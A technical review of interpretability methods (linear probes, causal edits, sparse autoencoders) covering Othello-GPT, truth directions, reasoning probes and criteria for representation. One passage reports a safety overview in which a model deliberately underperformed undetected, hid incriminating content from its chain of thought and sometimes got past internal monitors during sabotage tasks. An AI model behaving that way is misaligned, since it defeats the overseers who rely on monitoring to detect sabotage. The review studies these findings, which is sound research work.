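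| Edit | No edit made | Gradient steps | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy, because almost any damage can make a model worse, but few changes would make it predict exactly the moves that are legal on another board. The edits also work on boards that no game can produce, such as the one in the example, where white has just moved but the disc white placed is no longer white. A model that had only memorised which moves follow which games would have no memorised moves for such a board.

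### From the board to the next move

A successful edit shows that the board affects the prediction, but not how. Nanda and colleagues traced the first steps, in which attention in the first layer copies information about earlier moves to the current token. Some attention heads (the separate units that do this copying) attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. After this step alone, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Its accuracy on who owns each disc improves over the next layers.

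The activations also encode which discs the last move flipped. Subtracting this information for a flipped disc lowered the model's average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board without that flip. The model therefore uses this information, although subtracting it is less effective than directly editing the encoding of who owns the disc.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, examined how later layers turn the board into legal moves. For each MLP neuron, a unit that produces one number, they trained a decision tree to predict that number from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. Such a tree can express a rule like "F7 is empty, E6 is theirs and D5 is mine", the pattern that makes F7 legal in the example. In layer 5 (the sixth of eight, counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance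 in output for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, either of which makes a move there legal. They switched off the neurons for the first pattern and compared positions where only the first pattern applied with positions where only the second did. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second, and below a hundredth in 7.7% and 0.8%, respectively.

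The neurons therefore contribute to the patterns that their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved. Their method also cannot capture a neuron that follows a longer rule or responds gradually.

Nanda and colleagues found another sign of a second mechanism. If the model always worked out the board first, the correct board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves were sometimes readable first, and this happened more often towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the model's internal board in late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average. So the model uses the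 board throughout the game, but probably not for every prediction.

### Editing truth

Marks and Tegmark made similar edits along truth directions in Llama models. The edits made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is evidence that the model uses what their probes found. The predicted change is less specific than in Othello, because there are only two answers, and an edit that only made the word "true" more likely could also produce it.

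Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in their preprint *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They studied one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and one probe, the general truth direction t_G that Bürger and colleagues defined. They showed the model true and false statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False".

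They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how active it is. They then ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The first uses the size of w·d_i, which measures how strongly the probe weights the feature. The second uses the average size of the gradient of the model's True–False score with respect to f_i, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, a small share but well above the 0.6 expected by chance.

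Tiwari and colleagues removed groups of features by subtracting f_i d_i for each feature, then counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally sized groups that ranked high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random groups changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not broken its output. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller: removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

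In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features also changed the answers mostly in one direction, with 86 going from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arose because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the edit didn't make the model more honest. The edit may have weakened the model's tendency to say "True" more than its use of the facts.

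Removing all of t_G changed 18.1% of the answers, so the experiment does not show that the truth direction as a whole is unused. Removing a different group of 16 features, chosen by their contribution to the probe's score (w·d times activity), changed 17.6%. This method can select very different features from choosing by w·d alone, because a feature with w·d = 5 and an activity of 0.01 adds only 0.05 to the score, while one with w·d = 0.5 and an activity of 4 adds 2. The probe's largest weights were therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, but the probe still helped to find it.

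### When the information survives the edit

Jiang shows that a model can depend on a fact even when removing one direction has no effect, though this result is often taken as evidence that the model doesn't need the fact. Suppose an activation stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. If the model reads only the first number, its output fails, but if it also reads the second, its output stays the same even though it depends on y completely. The fact is still in the activation in both cases, so neither result shows what would happen if it were gone.

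Jiang checked this on five kinds of small networks, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, tracking how a series of swaps reorders three objects, and counting open brackets. After removing one probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the edit reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, even though the answer could still be decoded perfectly with the new probe.

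Jiang then repeated the removal with up to 100 directions, as in amnesic probing. On the first two tasks, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing many directions reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The networks had seemed not to use the information only because removing one direction left most of it in place.

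Repeated removal has limits too. In most of these networks, a new probe could still beat chance after 100 directions had been removed. On the odd/even task, one type of network lost almost all its accuracy, although a new probe could still read the answer 86% of the time. That type of network relied on the form of the information that the edit destroyed, but the result doesn't show what it would do if all the information were gone. In another network, no linear probe could beat chance by more than about one percentage point after 23 removals, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The answer could have survived in a nonlinear form, as a disc's colour does in Othello-GPT.

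A large drop can therefore show that a model uses a particular direction, provided that removing random directions causes a much smaller drop, but it does not show that the model needs the fact itself. The same limit applies to Tiwari and colleagues' finding that removing t_G changed 18.1% of answers. That figure may also understate how much the model relies on truth, because Bürger and colleagues could still read the truth of statements about cities after removing both of their directions.

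The choice of layer also affects the result of an edit. In Pythia-160M, trained on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction impaired the model most at layer 7. A researcher who edited only layer 11 would have underestimated how much the model uses the information.

### When the edit changes something else

An edit can also damage properties that researchers did not mean to change. If past-tense sentences in the training data are usually longer, a probe for tense may partly measure length, and removing its direction removes information about both. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the correct labels again after the removal and training it to use them. Word accuracy recovered fully after they removed the 12 word classes, but it rose only to 74% after they removed grammatical links, so that second removal had destroyed other information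 that BERT needed.

Removing enough directions will damage a model, whichever directions they are. On the bracket task, Jiang's transformer lost 59% of its accuracy above chance when 100 random directions out of 128 were removed, and 93% when the probe's directions were removed instead. The difference was much clearer with 32 directions, where the losses were 4% and 83%. Random directions are also a weak control if activations barely vary along them, because removing them then changes little. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also used random directions that remove as much of the activation as the direction being tested.

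Zhang and colleagues studied models trained on both images and text, and removed the direction that separates the two. In Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 points but did not harm accuracy on logical expressions. Removing the matched directions did not produce this pattern. Two other models have separate routes for understanding images and generating them. A probe could read spatial information from the understanding route, but every edit the researchers tried there damaged the models' abilities in general. They could not remove the spatial information separately, so this result leaves open whether the models use it.

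Successful edits can also mislead. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that an edit can change the output as if it had changed a feature, while working through a dormant pathway that has no effect on normal inputs. Suppose the first number in an activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number can strongly affect the answer, but it is 0 for every normal statement. Swapping either number between a true and a false statement doesn't change the answer, because the model ignores the first and the second is 0 in both.

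Now swap along the diagonal direction w = (1, 1)/√2, with h_A = (1, 0) for the true statement and h = (−1, 0) for the false one:

h′ = (−1, 0) + (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. A probe along w would also separate the statements perfectly, since their scores are 0.71 and −0.71. Both the probe and the edit would suggest that the model uses this direction to tell truth from falsehood, although it never does so on normal inputs.

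The Othello edits could in principle work this way, since they too add something to the activations. Singh and colleagues' experiment makes this less likely, because they switched off neurons that were active in ordinary games rather than adding anything. The moves that lost the most probability were the ones those neurons' rules describe.

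## Can a probe show that a model is reasoning?

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts, so the model uses the facts it has stored about the board. Reasoning also requires a model to derive a result that the input doesn't state and then use it to derive another. For example, a model might be asked, "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs, and 5 eggs break. How many are left?" Researchers have trained probes to predict three things about a model's work on such questions, and each has its own likely confound.

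| Target of the probe | In the example | What else the probe could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of reasoning | Deduction from the numbers given | Which collection of questions the example came from |
| Intermediate result | 36, the number of eggs before any broke | A value that the text alone makes easy to guess |
| Outcome | Whether the model will answer 31 | How hard the question is |

### Why written reasoning may not be enough

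Many current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, but this text may leave out part of the computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text. It still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

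Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers more than once. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Activations would then be the main remaining evidence of how a model reached its answer.

### The type of reasoning

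Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can detect which of these kinds of reasoning a question requires. They gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers.

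| Benchmark | Type assigned | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 (logic questions about a passage) | Deduction | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Induction | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI (choosing what best explains two observations) | Abduction | 2 | 91.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues probed the last token of the input, with the model's thinking mode switched off. At layer 32, a linear probe assigned all 750 questions to the right type in cross-validation, which tests a probe on questions it wasn't trained on. But all questions from the same benchmark have the same type label, so a probe that only recognised the benchmark would also score 100%. When they trained a probe to identify the benchmark, it scored 100%.

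The perfect score is a reason to doubt that the probe detected the type of reasoning. ARC questions probably require a mixture of reasoning types, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, so a probe that detected the type should have disagreed with some of the labels.

To find out how much of the score came from format, they predicted each activation h from the question's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction:

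r = h − ĥ(benchmark, number of options, response length)

A probe trained on the remainders r was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains. However, the calculation would have given nearly the same result even if the model had represented the type of reasoning perfectly.

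Suppose the regression has no penalty on its weights. Because it includes the benchmark, the remainders for each benchmark must average exactly zero. The benchmark determines the label, so the remainders for each type of reasoning also average zero. Now take a logistic probe with all its weights at zero, which gives every type a probability of 1/3. The slope of its loss with respect to the weights for type k is

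Σ_i (1/3 − y_ik) r_i = (1/3) Σ_i r_i − Σ_{i of type k} r_i = 0 − 0 = 0

where y_ik is 1 if question i has type k and 0 otherwise. Training a logistic probe is a convex problem, so a point with no slope is already the best solution, and the best probe is one that guesses. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, whose penalty leaves a small part of the averages behind, but this hardly changes the argument. They do concede that removing the benchmark may remove genuine signal. Their experiment shows that this design cannot identify the type of reasoning, and it leaves open whether the model represents it.

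They suggest that future work remove only the number of options and the response length. That would not be enough either, because their probe was still nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options, which also differ in vocabulary and subject.

One of their baselines also appears to be wrong. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. But two options always mean abduction, so the classifier can get all 250 of those questions right. If it answers "deduction" for the other 500, it gets 250 more right, for an accuracy of 500/750, or 66.7%. Format therefore explains more of the separation than they report.

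Two further tests address whether the model reasons differently from one benchmark to the next. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written solutions with short descriptions of the three types and assigned each solution to the most similar one. The assigned type matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, and they infer that the model mostly uses one strategy across the benchmarks. But with several hundred solutions, nine points above chance is more than luck would explain. The solutions also differ in subject matter, so this measure can't show whether they differ in strategy.

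The other test added the difference between two types' average activations while the model answered up to 15 questions it had previously got wrong. It then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

With 15 questions, these percentages amount to six correct answers versus fewer than five, so only a very large effect could have been detected. Correcting a wrong answer is also different from switching to another type of reasoning.

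### Crossing type with format

A better design would include every type of reasoning in every format. Suppose one number in the activation is the sum of a marker for type (+1 for deduction, −1 for abduction) and a marker for format (+5 for four options, −5 for two). The table shows what remains after subtracting each format's average.

| Question | Activation | Remainder, each type in one format | Remainder, each type in both formats |
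|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, four options | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Abduction, four options | 4 | not in the dataset | −1 |
| Deduction, two options | −4 | not in the dataset | 1 |
| Abduction, two options | −6 | 0 | −1 |

Subtracting the format also removes the type in the third column, but not in the fourth. If the model had no marker for type, the activations would be 5 and −5, and every remainder in the crossed design would be 0. The crossed design can therefore distinguish a model that has a type marker from one that doesn't.

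Balancing types and formats also makes format useless as a shortcut, even without any subtraction. With three types, three formats and the same number of questions in all nine combinations, each type is equally common within every format. A probe that detected only format would be right 33.3% of the time, while one that detected type could reach 100%. Researchers could then train the probe on two formats and test it on the third, to check that it had not learned a separate rule for each format.

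*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses a dataset of 30 logical structures, each written out in the same 20 topics, so a probe can't identify the structure from the topic. Doing the same for types of reasoning would be harder, because some wording belongs to the type itself. The number of options is easy to balance, but a question that calls for generalising from examples needs to list examples, and a deduction usually needs a rule with a word such as "all" or "if".

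### Words that accompany reasoning

Texts that contain reasoning also contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether supposed reasoning features respond to the reasoning or to these words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, like those in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on truth. Ma and colleagues followed earlier researchers in looking for features that are more active on chains of thought than on other text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features with the largest difference in activity.

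They then took ordinary web text and inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature. Adding a word like "wait" doesn't turn a web page into reasoning, so a feature that detects reasoning should hardly react. Depending on the combination, the insertions noticeably raised the activity of 45 to 90% of the features. For their main models, 23 to 66% of the features rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect.

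Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to try to write counterexamples for the features that did not react. A counterexample was either text without reasoning that activated the feature or a paraphrase of real reasoning that did not. They tested 248 features in this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

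They also offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Their simplified model describes an activation h by feature activities z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The columns of W are orthogonal feature directions, and the second term penalises activity. The solution moves each component of h towards zero by λ/2, and sets components smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose a cue word contributes a component of 3 in one direction, and the reasoning contributes 0.3 in each of 100 other directions. Both contributions have length 3, since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. With λ = 1, the cue's activity is 2.5, but the reasoning's components are all set to zero because 0.3 is less than λ/2 = 0.5.

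A linear probe doesn't have this weakness, because it can add up many small components if they point the same way in every text. But it can still learn the cue if it is trained to distinguish chains of thought from ordinary prose.

Zero out of 248 is less decisive than it looks, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a persistent search might find some even for a feature that usually follows reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and allow that reasoning may be spread over many features or take a nonlinear form.

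### Intermediate results

Looking for a particular intermediate result is a more specific test because the researcher can calculate what that result should be. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) looks for reasoning steps in the model's attention weights, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. It trains a probe to rebuild the problem's reasoning tree, a diagram of which statements lead to which conclusions. For an input of 100 tokens, the language model LLaMA has millions of attention weights, and a powerful probe could compute the tree from them on its own. The study therefore uses a simple probe and assumes that the model already does the task accurately.

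*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes how a small transformer trained only on symbolic problems finds the next step on a path through a tree. The model climbs from the goal, one level per layer. Suppose it is at A and must reach G, and the path down the tree runs from A through B and D to G. One layer gets from G to D and the next from D to B, so the next step is B. Probes at successive layers should then detect D before B. This order would be better evidence of reasoning than detecting B alone, because the model needs B for its output however it arrives at the answer.

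Ordinary language models face a similar task when a prompt describes something without naming it. To complete a sentence about the country nearest to the world's largest coral reef, a model can first identify the Great Barrier Reef and then recall Australia. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) compared such two-step prompts with prompts that include the missing name, using GPT-2 and related models. Sakarvadia then added the name to a model's activations at an attention layer. This raised the probability of the correct next word by up to 424%, which would turn 1% into about 5%.

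The experiment shows that the later layers can use the missing name when a researcher supplies it, and it suggests that the model gets some answers wrong because it fails to retrieve the name. It doesn't show that the model uses the name as an intermediate step when it answers correctly without help. Researchers could test that by finding the reef's representation in the activations of an unedited run, replacing it with another reef's and checking whether the predicted country changes to match.

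Some reasoning also involves options that a model considers and rejects, which never appear in its answer. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes three claims about such options: that the activations contain information about a possible future, that the model is computing that future, and that the result influences its choice. A probe tests only the first claim, and even then it can succeed by elimination. If only two paths are available, a probe that identifies the chosen path also identifies the rejected one.

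Sion removed this shortcut by using pairs of small symbolic worlds. In both worlds, the model chooses A over the same two alternatives, B and C. The path through B continues in one world, and the path through C continues in the other. The choice, the alternatives and the activations that stand for B and C are identical. A decoder that receives only these must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is right in exactly one and scores 50%.

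The probe scored 52.1%, which is not significantly above 50% (p = 0.18), though it had passed tests showing it could detect other information. Sion does not conclude that the model ignores its alternatives, since another probe or another layer might give a different result. A high score would not have proved that the model simulates the rejected path either, because the rules in the prompt differ between the two worlds and the activations could reflect that difference without any simulation.

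The chance of getting both worlds in a pair right depends on how the decoder guesses. If it guesses independently in each world, it gets both right 25% of the time. But if it always changes its answer between the two worlds, it gets either both right or both wrong, so it gets both right 50% of the time without any information. Sion found this problem in simulations before collecting the activations, and changed the measure to accuracy in single worlds.

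Stories are a less artificial test of whether models look ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. A language model then identified 23,355 events and marked whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Jung and colleagues probed the activations at the end of each event for the types of later events. For at least the next four events, the probes did better than a prediction based on how common each type is.

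The text of the story so far is a better baseline. Jung and colleagues embedded it with a separate model and trained the same kind of predictor on the embeddings. The probes on activations beat this baseline only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision. For later events, what looks like a plan may be only what a careful reader could expect from the story. They also steered one model, OLMo, towards or away from events that change relationships, and at high steering strengths the share of such events shifted as intended. The same method did not control Gemma, although the probes had predicted its events best.

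### Does the conclusion follow?

Truth probes became less accurate as statements required more steps, but those tests did not show whether the models could solve the harder problems at all. A test of logical validity is cleaner because the correct verdict depends on the premises and the researchers know exactly what it is.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the study that also used an ant on a grid, gave Qwen3 models 600 sets of premises. Each set appeared once with its correct conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single edit, such as a negation. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether the conclusion followed, so its answers were right exactly half the time and gave no information about which conclusions were correct.

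A linear probe on the model's activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The study trained the probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every structure. A baseline that measured how many words the conclusion shares with the premises reached only 0.759.

Most of this information had also reached the model's output. The yes–no margin is the score the model gives to "yes" minus the score it gives to "no", and the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is 5 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one. The valid conclusion has the higher margin, but the model answers "yes" to both. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 would change the answer for the invalid conclusion to "no".

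| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the yes–no margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

A single new threshold, chosen on other structures, raised the small model's accuracy to 81.0%. Showing it four solved examples had almost the same effect, mostly because the examples also corrected the threshold problem by shifting the margins so that they fell on both sides of zero. The largest model's accuracy was instead lower because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". Anyone who compared the probe only with the models' answers would greatly overestimate how much knowledge was hidden.

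The AUROC of 0.964 also overstates how much the small model reasons from the premises. A probe trained on the conclusions alone still had an AUROC of 0.817. An invalid conclusion often sounds less plausible by itself, and the AUROC for negated conclusions was 0.933. The most informative edits only swapped the roles of two things, which kept the same words and left the sentence grammatical. On these, the probe without premises scored only 0.592, while the probe with premises scored 0.915.

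That difference is good evidence that the model compares the conclusion with its premises, although it comes from only 46 such edits. It doesn't show that the model follows the proof, which has 8 to 16 steps. If a premise mentions the two things in the right roles, the model could notice the mismatch without deriving anything. The probe became accurate only in the middle layers, rising from at most 0.60 in the first four to about 0.95 by layer 16, so the model computes something about validity. Researchers would have to find the results of the individual steps to show that it computes the proof.

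### Will the answer be correct?

Models make more mistakes on harder questions, so a probe could predict whether a model will succeed by detecting difficulty rather than reasoning. In the same study, when the models had to write their own conclusions, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness on new structures better than any probe on the activations just before the answer.

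Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, avoid part of this problem by comparing activations within one chain of thought. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 25 reasoning tasks, once with a chain of thought and once with a direct prompt, which told the model to give only the answer. They copied each chain-of-thought token's activation at a late layer into the last position of the direct prompt. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

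Linear probes predicted these labels on questions outside their training data, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The models' accuracy on a task did not predict how well the probe worked on that task. Probes also worked on other tasks, but less well. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.71 for tasks of the same general kind and 0.65 for different kinds.

Position in the chain is a confound, because earlier activations are more often recovering. Suppose 40 of 100 early activations and 10 of 100 late ones are recovering. A probe that detects only position gives all early activations the same high score and all late ones the same low score. If we pick one recovering and one failed activation at random, the chance that the recovering one is early and the failed one is late is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The chance of a tie is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.48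 + 0.22 = 0.70.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two controls modelled on Hewitt and Liang's. One gives every position in the chain its own arbitrary label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any connection between the labels and the particular questions.

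| Labels | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Arbitrary label for each position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Position therefore explains little of the finding, but the controls do not rule out every simple cue. An activation taken just as the chain writes down a result may be recovering because it contains that result, and a probe could learn to detect tokens that state results. The probe would then predict when an answer is available without detecting how the model reached it.

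Mehrafarin and Konstas also used the labels to improve the model's direct answers. For each question, they averaged the recovering activations and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. They then turned the last activation of the direct prompt to point in that direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with a full chain of thought, while it wrote about a tenth as many tokens. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, above its 77% with a full chain.

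These gains don't show that the model had found the answer without help, because the researchers needed the correct answers to build the directions. Suppose each activation in a chain pushes the model towards a random option, A, B, C or D. If the correct answer is C, the activations labelled "recovering" are those that push towards C, so their average also pushes towards C. Selecting activations this way would produce the right answer even for a question the model cannot solve. This explanation is weaker for arithmetic problems, because they have no short list of options and the model still wrote out brief calculations.

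In line with this caution, a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task did no better on new questions than the direct prompt, with accuracy of 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a regression to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but it did not improve accuracy.

### A correct position on an incoherent map

A model can also hold a correct intermediate state and still draw inconsistent inferences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations, which by the standards of most probing studies would show that they had learned the map.

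Vafa and colleagues then compared different routes to the same place. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same sequences of turns are possible after both. A model can predict a legal next turn after each route, and a probe can identify the right intersection both times, while the model accepts "north, north, left" after only one of them. Vafa and colleagues found many such inconsistencies. The street map they reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist, and the models often failed to reach the destination when forced to take detours. *World Modeling in Transformers* decoded almost perfect coordinates for Manhattan intersections, but that result would not by itself rule out this kind of failure.

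In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues applied a similar idea to physics. They trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted future positions accurately, then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. The formula that best described its outputs was not Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. Someone who had tested only the predicted positions could have concluded that the transformer had learned Newton's law. The transformer was small and trained on one kind of data, so a large language model might generalise better.

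## When may one say that a model represents a fact?

Researchers can agree on a probe's score and the effect of an edit but still disagree about whether the model represents the fact, because they mean different things by "represent". Several philosophers have proposed criteria that make this disagreement easier to test.

### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

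For the first condition, a probe's average loss on new inputs must fall below a chosen threshold. The second requires an edit a that makes the property harder to read but leaves other properties alone. If the output then gets worse, the model was using the information. For every suitable probe g of the property, and every suitable probe g_Y of another property Y, the edit must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

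D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

H is the uncertainty of a probe's prediction in bits, and D_KL measures how far two predictions differ. Suppose a probe gives a noun a 90% probability of being singular, so the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. An edit that lowers the probability to 50% raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, as required. If the same edit changes the prediction of a probe for another property from 90% to 88%, the difference is only 0.003 bits. If it changed that second prediction from 90% to 50%, the difference would be 0.53 bits, and the edit would have changed both properties.

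The second requirement prevents false conclusions. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT should assign "waves" a higher probability than "wave". An edit meant to remove information about whether nouns are singular or plural might also destroy the information about which noun goes with the verb. BERT would then stop assigning "waves" the higher probability, even if it had never used the information the edit was meant to remove.

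A suitable probe could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read the activations. Harding leaves open which probes qualify, but interprets control tasks as excluding some. Later layers presumably don't memorise an arbitrary label for each word, so a probe that can do so is a poor stand-in. Amnesic probing only approximates what the definition requires. It considers only linear probes, and it removes everything they can read about the property, although the definition requires only an increase in uncertainty. Removing more than necessary is more likely to damage other properties.

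The condition about misrepresentation separates representations from traces. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but a missing ring is not a mistake, because the tree doesn't use its rings to keep track of its age. Harding's test is to correct a wrong state and see whether the output improves. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, editing the activations to shift the suitable probes' output towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

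Researchers introduced an error into Othello-GPT by changing a disc's colour in its activations. The model then predicted moves that were illegal in the real game but legal on the edited board, as a player might after misremembering one disc. Researchers could also use Harding's test to explain the model's own errors. They would take the rare positions where it predicts an illegal move without any edit, look for a square that the probe shows wrongly, and correct that square.

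*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects two parts of this account. It does not require misrepresentation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. A map that places every city 100 kilometres too far north still shows which of two cities is further north. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general.

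### Four conditions for belief

A truth probe is supposed to find something like a belief, which has a broader role than a record of one grammatical property. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires the probe's output to be mostly true on questions whose answers the model should have learned, such as whether Paris is in France. Questions about free will or next year's economy are unsuitable for this test. If the output is a degree of confidence x, the scoring rule should give the highest expected score for reporting one's actual confidence. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a score of 1 − (1 − x)² if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone who is 80% confident can expect 0.84 by reporting 0.8, but only 0.80 by reporting 1.

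This is stricter than a test of ranking. The probe that correctly ranked the answers about the B58 gave "Volvo" a score of only 0.08. Treated as a degree of confidence, that score would receive 0.15, while 50% confidence would receive 0.75.

Coherence means that the outputs should be consistent with one another. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and a method that works on two statements should also work when "and" joins them. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't accept both "even" and "odd". Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence is too weak by itself, as the failures of contrast-consistent search showed.

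Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. If truth lies along the same line in activation space for two subjects but points in opposite directions, decoding both counts as using two methods. Marks and Tegmark found that affirmative and negated statements about cities had different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein took as weak evidence against uniformity. Bürger and colleagues found a general direction that works for both kinds of statement, which weakens that evidence. The requirement is partly practical, since a different code for every subject would hardly help anyone discover what a model believes.

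The use criterion requires a representation to guide the model's output as a belief would. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and researchers push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice.

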